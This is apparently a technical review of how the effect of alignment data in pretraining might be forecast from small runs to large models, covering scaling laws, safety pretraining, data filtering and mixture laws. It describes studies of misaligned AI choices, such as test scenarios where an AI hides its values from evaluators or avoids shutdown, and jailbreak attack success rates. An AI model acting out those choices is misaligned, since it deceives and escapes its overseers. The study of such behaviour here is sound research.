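# Forecasting the effect of alignment data in pretraining as language models grow

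## What exactly is being forecast, and in which units?

Alignment data is text that developers add to a language model's training corpus so that the finished model behaves more safely or closer to what they intend. It takes the form of articles, stories, dialogues or textbook chapters, and the model learns from it as it does from any other training text, by predicting what comes next. Developers have to decide how much to add and when in training to add it. A large training run costs too much to repeat for each option, so the natural plan is to test the options on small models and apply the results to the large one. Whether that can work depends partly on which quantity the small runs are supposed to predict, because researchers report several that sound similar but change differently as models grow.

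### Training stages and the text itself

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of a word in English. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and "a 7B model" has seven billion of them. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The loss is the average error of these predictions, so lower is better.

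Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large corpus, mostly web pages. Midtraining is a shorter stage that follows, using selected documents in the same plain-text format. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), developers use it to improve data quality, change the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and lengthen the stretch of text the model can handle at once. Post-training then uses instructions, preferences or rewards to turn the resulting "base model" into an assistant.

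*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and describes it only as shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. That range is wide enough to include the two models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which each received 1.26 trillion tokens of midtraining, more than twice as many as some models in alignment research are trained on in total.

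Alignment data comes in several kinds. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) uses generated news articles, research papers and science fiction in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) rewrites harmful web text to keep the facts and explain the danger, producing about 100 billion tokens. It also turns the most harmful pages into dialogues in which one speaker refuses a request and explains why. In addition, it inserts safety labels, which are special tokens, into harmful passages so that the model learns to associate them with such text. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) trains models on documents that discuss the developer's specification, a written account of how the model should behave.

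The measured amount of this material depends on what is counted. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues insert the label with a 5% chance at each token position of a harmful passage. Counting only the labels gives an amount about twenty times smaller than counting the passages around them.

### Scaling laws and the 20-token rule

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a measured result to model size, data or compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final loss with

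L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. The other letters are fitted constants.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. With fixed compute, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, and the loss formula shows which split gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that split in three ways and each time found that parameters and tokens should grow in nearly equal proportion. Their estimates come to about 20 tokens per parameter: 20.2 billion tokens for a 1B model, 205.1 billion for a 10B model and 1.5 trillion for a 67B model. They tested the forecast by training Chinchilla, a 70B model, on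 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher, a 280B model trained with the same compute. This is about as good as forecasting from small runs gets, but the check compared only two full-scale runs.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer with many users will therefore often prefer a smaller model trained for much longer. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. An August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in downloadable models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models used about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The optimum also depends on the corpus. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining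 Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts it at 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two other collections of web text.

That comparison depends on whether we count total or active parameters, because many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. That is about 21 tokens per total parameter, which is close to Chinchilla-optimal, or about 670 per active parameter, which would make the model heavily overtrained.

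### Why developers use proxy runs

A proxy run is a smaller or shorter training run that stands in for a larger one. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to use proxy runs. A team can train one small model on each candidate corpus and pick the best corpus, or it can train models of several sizes on each corpus, fit a scaling law and extrapolate. Work on data mixtures, meaning the proportions of the different sources in a corpus, also relies on proxy runs. One family of these methods assumes that the mixtures rank in largely the same order on the large model as on the small one (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*).

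The ranking of data recipes on small models sometimes differs from the ranking on large ones. At small scale, benchmark accuracy is noisy or no better than guessing, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), so the candidates all look alike. Training settings can also change the order. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), small models trained at their usual learning rates ranked data recipes with a correlation below 0.75 to the ranking on large models (1 would be the same order). With learning rates under 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92. These results are for ordinary data and ordinary measures of quality, and the effect of alignment data is harder to measure.

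### Uplift and what it depends on

The quantity of interest is uplift, the difference in a behaviour score between a model that received alignment data and an otherwise matched control:

U(N, D, d, r, p, T) = score with alignment data − score of the control

N and D are model size and total training tokens, as before. The dose d is the number of alignment tokens seen in training, r is the repetition count, p is their placement in the run, and T is the post-training. For scores where lower is better, such as the rate of harmful answers, the sign flips.

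In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave their control model as many tokens of unrelated ordinary text as the other model received of alignment data, so that extra training alone could not produce the difference between them. In one of their tests, they measured how often a model of roughly 110 billion parameters followed rules that its fine-tuning examples had never demonstrated. It followed them 53% of the time, against 19% for the control, an uplift of 34 percentage points.

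Because uplift is a difference between two runs, it includes the noise of both. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1B models several times with different random seeds and found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks for some corpora. If two independent runs each vary that much, their difference has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so an uplift of three points from a single pair of runs could easily be chance. Their tasks were multiple-choice questions, and behaviour scores may vary more or less than that.

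Dose and repetition count need separate entries because the same dose can contain different amounts of distinct text. A dose of 1.4 billion tokens might be 1.4 billion distinct tokens used once, or 350 million repeated so that each is used four times.

Placement is harder to isolate because a later start also means less safety data. Sam and colleagues trained 1.7B models on 600 billion tokens and introduced their safety data at the start, after 20% of the run or after 60%. If the safety data keeps a constant share of the text once it begins, starting at 60% provides only 40% of the full dose. A test of timing alone would need a share two and a half times as high for that run.

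Post-training belongs in the formula because it can remove the effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model that became less aligned in settings close to the training documents after midtraining on the misaligned documents from Tice and colleagues. The effects tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning, so a forecast for a base model may not hold for the assistant that people use.

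### Three forecasts from the same small runs

A developer might use small runs to rank two interventions, to predict the uplift at a given fraction, or to find the best fraction. The fraction is alignment tokens divided by all tokens in a stated part of training. People tend to confuse these three goals, but success at one is only weak evidence of success at the others.

Ranking is the least demanding forecast, since it only has to identify which corpus will be better. Magnusson and colleagues tested it on 25 corpora and found that the ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus at 1 billion in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. They trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size and each small run uses only about 2% of the compute of a large one. None of the eight methods they tried for extrapolating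 scaling laws predicted the better corpus more accurately for the same compute. These results are encouraging for choosing between, say, stories and refusal dialogues, but the study didn't test alignment data, and its target model was small by current standards.

Forecasting the uplift at a given fraction means predicting a number, and the test is how far off that number is. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats rankings and scores separately, using "decision accuracy" for rankings and prediction error for scores. Suppose stories give an uplift of 12 points on a small model and refusals give 8, while on the large model they give 3 and 2. A forecast that used the small model's figures would get the ranking right but put both uplifts four times too high.

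Forecasting the best fraction takes the most information: the uplift at several fractions, the loss of general ability at each, and a decision about how to weigh one against the other. Even good uplift forecasts may not be enough to find it. If the uplift hardly changes between 1% and 5%, a proxy run may predict it well at both fractions, yet a small error in the measured uplift or loss will greatly change which fraction looks best. In that case the error may not matter much to the developer, at least for safety.

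### A fraction of what?

The same run can accurately be said to contain very different fractions of alignment data, depending on whether the denominator is one training stage or the whole run. In their study of 6.9B models, Tice and colleagues put about 500 million alignment tokens into a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens. In another version, they put them into a final stage of 1 billion tokens, with the rest made up of replay data (ordinary training text mixed in to limit forgetting). Those 500 million tokens are half of the final stage, about 1% of the midtraining stage, and about 0.09% of the 551 billion tokens in the whole run that includes the final stage. They would be 0.04% of a midtraining stage as long as that of LLM-jp-4.

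The amount of alignment data can also change while its fraction stays the same. Baines and colleagues always mixed alignment documents and replay data one to one, so alignment documents made up half of the midtraining stage in every run, but the amount of alignment midtraining ranged from 1 million to 1 billion tokens.

This gets worse as models grow. The table shows three models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, first with alignment data fixed at 1% of the whole run, then with it fixed at 500 million tokens.

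| Model size | Total tokens | Dose at a fraction of 1% | Fraction at a dose of 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 20 billion | 0.2 billion | 2.5% |
| 7B | 140 billion | 1.4 billion | 0.36% |
| 70B | 1.4 trillion | 14 billion | 0.036% |

Suppose 1% alignment data works well on the 1B model. Applying that result to the 70B model could mean keeping the same fraction, which takes 14 billion alignment tokens, or the same dose, which takes 0.2 billion, 70 times fewer. Experiments at one model size and one run length cannot show which plan is better, because the fraction and the dose always rise and fall together. Separating their effects requires runs that differ in total tokens, model size, or preferably both.

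Overtraining also weakens the relationship between model size and dose. At 1,900 tokens per parameter, 1% of the run for an 8B model is about 150 billion tokens, more than ten times the dose for the 70B model in the table. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1% would be 330 billion tokens. The rewritten web corpus of Maini and colleagues, which they described as the largest synthetic safety dataset at the time, would cover less than a third of that. To keep the fraction at 1%, a developer would have to generate much more text or train on the same documents more than three times.

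## What does alignment data in pretraining do at a single model size?

Adding alignment data can greatly change a model's behaviour, at least on tests that resemble the added documents. The evidence comes from a few experiments on models of 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These experiments measure different behaviours, and most compare a single amount of alignment data with none.

### From labels to new documents

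Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of the idea in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained 124M-parameter models on 3.32 billion tokens and used a classifier to score every sentence for toxicity. They put a "good" or "bad" token in front of each sentence so that the model could learn from offensive text without learning to produce it by default. When they started the model's output with the "good" token, its text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Filtering out offensive documents also lowered toxicity, but the filtered model did worse on a reading test. Labelling all the training text worked better than labelling only the last half or the last tenth.

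Korbak and colleagues note that Google labelled part of the pretraining data for its PaLM 2 model in a similar way. Later researchers moved from labelling existing text to writing new text. Maini and colleagues did both, and Sam and colleagues then studied when in pretraining to start. Tice and colleagues dropped the labels and added documents about AI systems. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies their approach to one value, compassion for animals, and compares documents with question-and-answer pairs.

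### Rewriting harmful web pages

Maini and colleagues trained 1.7B models on text that they had scored for harm from 0 to 5. They left pages scoring 0 unchanged, rewrote those scoring 1 to 3, and turned those scoring 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues. They then reworked the dialogues into a dataset called Moral Education, which consists of educational articles about why the harmful requests are wrong.

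The last step added the safety labels, which also help when the finished model generates text. At each step of generation, a procedure called Safe Beam Search compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the label.

Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Before any post-training, the rate was 44% for a model pretrained on ordinary data and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. After post-training that included examples of refusals, every version scored close to zero. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on grade-school maths problems, which contain nothing harmful, and the rate rose again to 38.8% for the ordinary model and 8.4% for the model trained with the full safety-pretraining recipe.

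The table shows the rate after this maths fine-tuning as each kind of data was added, without the labels. The last column is the average score on nine tests of general ability.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| All web text, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not reported |
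| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but in their figures the biggest drop, 10.2 points, came from the rewritten pages. The steps are also cumulative, so each model probably had more safety text than the one before, as well as a new kind. The fall from 25.1% to 20.0% when moral education was added could therefore come from the moral content or simply from the additional safety text.

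The labels worked better when they were in the pretraining data than when they were introduced only in fine-tuning. The attack success rate after the maths problems was about 8% with labels in pretraining, compared with about 30% with labels only in fine-tuning.

General ability barely changed, although some of the tests used to measure it could hardly have revealed a loss. On MMLU, a four-choice exam covering many subjects, all the models scored between 27% and 29%, and guessing gives 25%. It is also unclear whether the recipe makes models refuse too much. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that touch on controversial topics, but their introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from excessive refusals.

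### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues asked whether a model's behaviour as an AI assistant depends on how its training text portrays AI. If much of that text describes AI systems that deceive people or seize power, a model prompted to act as an AI may predict that it would do the same. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

To test it, they compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each had 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion tokens in midtraining, and the models differed in what the researchers removed or added:

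- The control model had the ordinary corpus.
- For the filtered model, a keyword blocklist removed text about AI and about hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000. This took out 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeated pages from the remainder filled the gap.
- The third model had the ordinary corpus plus generated documents in which AI systems behave badly. These came to 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining, or about 1% of each stage.
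- The fourth model had the same amount of text about AI systems that behave well.

The test has 4,174 questions that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from published material on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI has to design its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' specification or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The misaligned option always has some appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

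The researchers also generated matching training documents for 2,671 of the questions, about 2,800 of each kind per question. These questions came from sources such as articles and podcasts. The aligned documents show an AI in a similar situation choosing the aligned action and explain why it rejected the other. The remaining 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any post-training. Its last row comes from an additional run.

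| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |
| AI-related text removed and aligned documents added | 4% | 4% |

The aligned documents improved results by 36 points on the matched questions and 34 on the others, so the model had not just memorised answers to particular scenarios. But both sets have the same author and format, and they cover similar worries about AI. The effect therefore carries over to new questions of a familiar kind, which is a fairly weak form of generalisation. The models hardly differed on a test of broad personality traits such as openness and extraversion.

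The kind of document also mattered a lot. In further midtraining runs, Tice and colleagues tried 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a friendly AI, and 346 million tokens of stories about a virtuous character named by a special token. Both did much worse than the roughly 500 million tokens of scenario documents. This could have been because much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, or because these stories were less like the test questions. Token counts are therefore of little use for forecasting unless the small and large runs use the same kind of text.

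#### How far to trust the numbers

The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The control's 45% is close to that. The control also had the strongest preference for one position among the models they trained or compared at this stage, though they describe the bias as small for most of the models. Some of the gap between 45% and 31% may therefore come from how well each model handled the format. The 9% is harder to explain this way, because a habit of picking one position pulls the score towards 50%.

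The researchers prepared the models for this format by including 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining, twice the amount of alignment data in that stage. A smaller proxy model might still not learn the format, and it would then score near 50% regardless of which documents it was trained on. The small run would show no uplift, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the alignment data has no effect.

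Each condition also had only one training run, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $35,000. The published error bars, of up to 2 points, cover only changes in the wording and order of the questions. The 36-point uplift is far larger than the standard deviation of up to 2.8 points that the results of Magnusson and colleagues suggest for such differences. The rise from 45% to 51% with misaligned documents is only about two standard deviations, and there was no rise on the unmatched questions. The 6-point rise is probably real, because the same kind of documents had a clearer effect in runs that added them late.

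Tice and colleagues measured general ability after post-training, using seven tests. The control averaged 49%, the model with aligned documents throughout averaged 45%, and versions that received them only late averaged 47%. The model with aligned documents throughout scored 11 points below the control on each of two reasoning tests, ARC Easy and PIQA, but no lower on instruction following.

However, those two losses almost disappeared when the researchers combined aligned documents with filtering, and the score on maths problems fell by 11 points instead. If the documents damaged these abilities, the same scores should fall both times. Much of the unevenness may be noise between runs.

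### Should developers remove harmful text or keep it?

Most leading developers do at least some filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering harmful content during pretraining and a separate safety stage afterwards. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, training only on pages with a score of 0 raised the attack success rate by 5 points, even though removing harmful examples would seem to stop a model from imitating them. They argue that a model that has never been trained on harmful material does not learn how to respond to it.

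Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained 1B models on a fixed amount of clean web text and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of abusive content. When 4chan text made up 10% of the corpus, the toxicity of the untreated model rose from 41 to 50 on a scale of 0 to 100.

The 10% model was also much easier to correct with activation steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes. Weak steering lowered the 10% model's toxicity to 16, while even strong steering lowered the clean model's only to 20. The strong steering also made the clean model worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of 2.88 compared with 2.65 for the weakly steered 10% model.

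Their explanation is that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in directions it also uses for unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those concepts too. With more examples, toxicity gets a more separate direction. They saw this in a toy model. In the 1B models, simple classifiers applied to the internal activations detected toxicity slightly more accurately when the training data included 4chan text.

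*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered documents on dual-use biology, meaning research with both peaceful and dangerous applications, out of the training data of 6.9B models. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, and general ability did not suffer. The filtered models then withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times more than existing post-training safeguards could. The models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

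To reconcile these findings, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities. Precise facts about a pathogen appear in few documents, and a model cannot easily work them out without reading those documents. A model doesn't need such facts to be rude or willing to help with a crime. As evidence, they found that filtering did not consistently make models from Maini and colleagues more resistant to fine-tuning attacks.

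Rathi and Radford removed medical text from pretraining and then trained the models to refuse medical questions. The filtered models learned to refuse better than the unfiltered one, so a model does not always need to know a subject well to refuse to discuss it.

The division between knowledge and propensities explains most of these results, but it fits those of Tice and colleagues less well. Choosing a misaligned action is a propensity, yet removing AI-related text reduced its rate from 45% to 31%. Part of the disagreement may come from when researchers measure the effect. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, toxic data made the untreated model worse and the corrected model better. Similarly, the model that Tice and colleagues trained on misaligned documents throughout was worse than the control before post-training but better afterward. A small run that stops before post-training could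 therefore get even the sign of the effect wrong.

Filtering also has practical problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high costs, classification errors and damage to dataset quality, and notes that whether a text is harmful often depends on context. A developer who wants to change propensities can avoid much of this by adding aligned documents to an unfiltered corpus. This reduced misaligned choices to 9%, and filtering the corpus as well reduced them by only another 5 percentage points.

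Adding documents can also fail. O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately false biology texts into the last stage of training, hoping to make the dangerous knowledge even harder to recover. The texts brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and they often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that exposure to biological language helped the models guess the answers. Alignment documents might similarly raise a model's multiple-choice score by making the vocabulary familiar, without much changing how the model would act.

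### Partial curves for amount and size

Li and colleagues offer the most detail on how the effect changes with the amount of data. They trained models at six fractions of 4chan text, from 0% to 25%, with two runs at each. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text. They also tried two common post-training methods at fractions up to 20%: supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

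| Fraction of 4chan text | Toxicity after supervised fine-tuning | Toxicity after preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

The same pretraining data gives an improvement of 12 points with one method and less than 2 with the other. The best fraction is also unclear. After preference optimisation, 15% is slightly better than 10% on this toxicity benchmark and slightly worse on a second, and both differences are under one point. These curves describe harmful text in a 1B model. A curve for text that shows good behaviour could look quite different, since there is less reason to expect that adding more of it would eventually make correction harder.

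Maini and colleagues also varied the density of their safety labels. They placed labels at 3%, 5% or 10% of the positions in harmful passages, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. This result helps a developer choose the label density, but not the number of rewritten pages or refusal dialogues to add.

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, removing individual medical tokens left a model that predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the compute. A developer who judged either method by the smallest models would have underestimated its effect on larger ones.

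The trend may not hold for other kinds of filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large, sufficiently trained models benefit from text that quality filters would normally discard. That study concerns low-quality and irrelevant text rather than harmful text, but it suggests that the case for filtering can weaken as well as strengthen with scale.

Tice and colleagues tested aligned documents at only one model size and mainly at one fraction, about 1%. Their late-insertion runs used about a tenth of that amount, but they also changed when the documents appeared in training, so they do not isolate the effect of amount. Much less data might produce almost the same 36-point uplift, or halving the data might lose a good part of it.

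Checkpoints saved during midtraining suggest that the effect of adding more data levels off, because the models usually reached their final rate of misaligned choices fairly early in that stage. But a checkpoint is an imperfect substitute for a finished run with less data. The learning rate is still high, and behaviour may shift again as it falls.

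## How do mixture scaling laws predict a large run from small ones?

Researchers have measured many of the curves for ordinary training data that are still missing for alignment data. They train small models on different proportions of web text, code, books and other sources, then fit a mixture scaling law, which is a formula that predicts loss and takes the proportions as an input. They use it to choose the proportions for a larger model. The better laws can predict to within a few percent the loss of a model several times larger than the ones used to fit them. None of the studies in this section included alignment data, and only one reports fitting sources with shares as small as alignment data usually has.

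### The data mixing law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, started with two sources, GitHub code and web pages. They trained models of 70 million and 160 million parameters on 30 billion tokens each, with code making up between 25% and 75% of the text. When they subtracted a constant from the loss on code, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as the share of code rose. In other words, the loss followed an exponential curve. For any number of sources M, they extended this to

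L_i = c_i + k_i exp(t_i1 r_1 + t_i2 r_2 + … + t_iM r_M)

The terms are:

- L_i is the loss on held-out text of type i, such as code that the model did not train on.
- r_j is the share of source j in the training text. The shares add up to 1.
- c_i is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove.
- k_i sets the size of the part that the mixture can change.
- t_ij is the effect of source j on text of type i. If it is negative, adding more of source j lowers the loss on that text.

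The formula holds for one model size and one length of training. When Ye and colleagues fitted it to five groups of sources from the Pile, a public training corpus, most of the effects between groups were close to zero, so the loss on each type of text depended mainly on how much of that type the model had trained on. But training on dialogue lowered the loss on web text, while training on code and mathematics raised the loss on prose.

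They chose this formula from four candidates by fitting each to 24 mixtures of three sources and testing it on eight others. The chosen formula had an average error of 0.037 on code and less than 0.01 on books and web pages. Always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest loss gave errors of 0.88 on code and 0.10 to 0.13 on the other two. One other candidate was about as accurate but needed more coefficients.

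Ye and colleagues point out that predicting how an untried mixture will perform is easier than most forecasting, because each data source's share must lie between 0 and 1. An untried mixture therefore usually falls between mixtures already tried.

### A worked fit with two sources

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a developer trains three small models on mixtures of code and web text, then measures each model's loss on code and on web text. The final model will mostly handle ordinary text, so the developer weights code at 10% and web text at 90% in the overall loss.

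| Share of code in training | Loss on code | Loss on web text | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.200 | 2.840 | 2.776 |
| 50% | 1.720 | 2.900 | 2.782 |
| 75% | 1.432 | 3.020 | 2.861 |

With only two sources, the share of code determines the share of web text, so the law reduces to L = c + k exp(t r), where r is the share of code. Three evenly spaced mixtures are enough to fit the three coefficients. The loss on code falls by 0.480 from the first mixture to the second and by 0.288 from the second to the third, so each increase of 25 percentage points in code shrinks the removable part of the loss, k exp(t r), to 0.6 of its previous size. This gives t = ln(0.6)/0.25 = −2.04, c = 1 and k = 2.

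For an untried mixture with 40% code, the predicted loss on code is 1 + 2 exp(−2.04 × 0.4), or about 1.88. The same steps give a curve for web text, where the loss rises with the share of code. Its predicted loss at 40% code is 2.87, which makes the predicted overall loss 2.772. The lowest overall loss the two curves predict is 2.771, at about 35% code. That share is far above the 10% weight of code in the target because, in this example, adding a little code greatly lowers the loss on code and barely raises the loss on web text.

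The minimum is very flat. Moving from 35% to 50% code raises the overall loss by only 0.011, so a small error in the curves could shift the estimated best share of code by ten percentage points or more. A real fit uses more runs than coefficients, so the noise in individual runs partly averages out.

### Extrapolating to longer runs, larger models and new mixtures

Fitting this law directly at the target size would require many full-size runs. Ye and colleagues instead trained models of 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, using 20 mixtures, and extrapolated in three steps to a 1B model trained on 100 billion tokens:

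1. For each mixture and model size, they fitted a power law to the loss during training and used it to predict the loss after 100 billion tokens.
2. For each mixture, they fitted a power law to those predictions across the four model sizes and extended it to 1 billion parameters.
3. They fitted the mixing law to the 20 predicted losses of the 1B model and searched it for the best mixture.

The order matters because the mixing law in the third step is fitted entirely to predicted losses, so any error in the first two steps carries over into it. In separate checks, the average error was 0.02 for extending training from 30 to 100 billion tokens, and 0.003 for predicting the 410M model from the three smaller ones. The 0.02 error is larger than the difference in loss between 35% and 50% code in the worked example. Such errors could change which mixture looks best, but only if they affect some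 mixtures more than others.

Ye and colleagues then trained the 1B model on the mixture that the law had selected. It took 73% as many steps to match the final loss of a model trained on the corpus's default mixture. They estimated that the default mixture would need 48% more steps to match the final loss of the selected mixture. The predicted losses were somewhat too low but put the two mixtures in the right order. They also trained 1B models on four mixtures from two earlier methods, DoGE and DoReMi, which adjust the shares while a small proxy model trains. The law's mixture had the lowest loss of all six. This is a good result for choosing a mixture, although the procedure was designed to reduce the same loss used in the comparison.

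In this demonstration, the procedure also used more than five times as much compute as the run it was meant to plan. Each of the twenty mixtures needed four small runs, which together took about 28% of the compute of the 1B run. The procedure saves compute only when the target run is much larger than the small runs, and in such cases Ye and colleagues expect it to take between a fiftieth and a fifth of the target run's compute.

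Picking the best mixture at the smallest size and using it unchanged for the large run would take less compute. Ye and colleagues tested whether rankings hold across model sizes by ranking 20 mixtures at several sizes. The largest group that kept the same order at every size contained only ten mixtures. The general trend was similar across sizes, so many of the mixtures that swapped places may have been nearly equal in quality.

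### BiMix and RegMix

Two other methods from 2024 made simpler assumptions. Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, predict the loss from a source's own share and the number of training steps s:

L_i = (A_i / r_i^α_i) × (B_i / s^β_i + C_i)

The first part falls as the source's share grows, and the second falls as training continues. Because the parts are multiplied, doubling a source's share reduces its loss by the same percentage at any point in training. BiMix needs only five coefficients per source, but model size isn't one of its inputs. It also assumes the other sources are interchangeable, so replacing books with web text would not change the predicted loss on code if code's share stayed the same.

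Ge and colleagues report a mean error below 0.2% when predicting the loss at the end of a run of about 100 billion tokens. This was a relatively easy test because they had fitted the law to measurements taken every 5 billion tokens up to that point. In a harder test, they fitted the law to four mixtures of 22 sources from the Pile and predicted the training curves for two new mixtures. The mean R-squared, the proportion of the variation in the measurements that the law explains, was about 0.97, but it was only 0.79 for the worst-predicted source.

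RegMix, which Liu, Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains many small models on random mixtures, fits a regression that predicts loss from each domain's share of the mixture, and searches for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. It has no formula for scale, so it ranks mixtures but doesn't forecast how well the large model will do. Chen and colleagues describe it as one of the methods that assume this ranking is stable across model sizes. It can work well for ranking alone. In experiments by Ge and colleagues, 1B models trained on a RegMix mixture performed about as well on question-answering tests as those trained on a BiMix mixture.

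### Why the additive law gives one best mixture for every size

In 2025, mixture laws appeared that take model size, training tokens and proportions together. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, added a mixture term to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + 1/(C_1 r_1^γ_1 + … + C_M r_M^γ_M) + A/N^α + B/D^β

They call this the additive law. As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The shares appear only in the second term, and N and D appear only in the last two. Making the model larger therefore lowers the predicted loss of every mixture by the same amount, so the predicted best mixture is the same at every model size.

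Their joint law keeps the second term but also makes A and B depend on the shares:

A = (C^A_1 r_1 + … + C^A_M r_M)^γ^A, and similarly for B

Mixtures can now differ in how much they gain from a larger model. In an invented example, mixture P has a loss of 2.00 from the parts that do not depend on model size and 0.60 from the part that does. Mixture Q has 2.10 and 0.40. N^α is four times as large for the larger model, so the size-dependent part of each loss shrinks to a quarter.

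| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture P | 2.00 + 0.60 = 2.60 | 2.00 + 0.15 = 2.15 |
| Mixture Q | 2.10 + 0.40 = 2.50 | 2.10 + 0.10 = 2.20 |

Q is better on the small model and P on the large one. An additive law fitted to the small runs would predict that Q is better on both.

Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using seven sources, and predicted the losses of larger models on new mixtures. On 3B models, the average error was 1.39% for the additive law and 1.30% for the joint law. The error on individual sources ranged from about 0.3% on a cleaned web corpus to 4.45% on Wikipedia with the additive law. The additive law was more accurate on five of the seven sources, but the joint law had a lower average error, mainly because it halved the error on Wikipedia.

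They also trained 7B models on 150 billion tokens. One used the mixture that the additive law predicted would give the lowest average loss across sources. Another used the mixture predicted to give the lowest loss on OpenHermes, a small dataset of instructions and answers that was not in the training corpus. On a broad set of tests called CORE, the first model scored 56 and the second 58, compared with 53 for equal shares of every source and 52 for the corpus's standard mixture. The OpenHermes result is encouraging because a developer can choose a mixture for text that resembles the intended use, even if the model won't train on that text.

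Fitting the laws used about four times as much compute as one of these 7B runs. That ratio should usually be lower in practice. Shukor and colleagues found that 10 to 20 mixtures are enough for a good fit, which is fewer than they used at most of the smaller sizes, and real target runs are usually far longer than 150 billion tokens.

### How far does the best mixture move?
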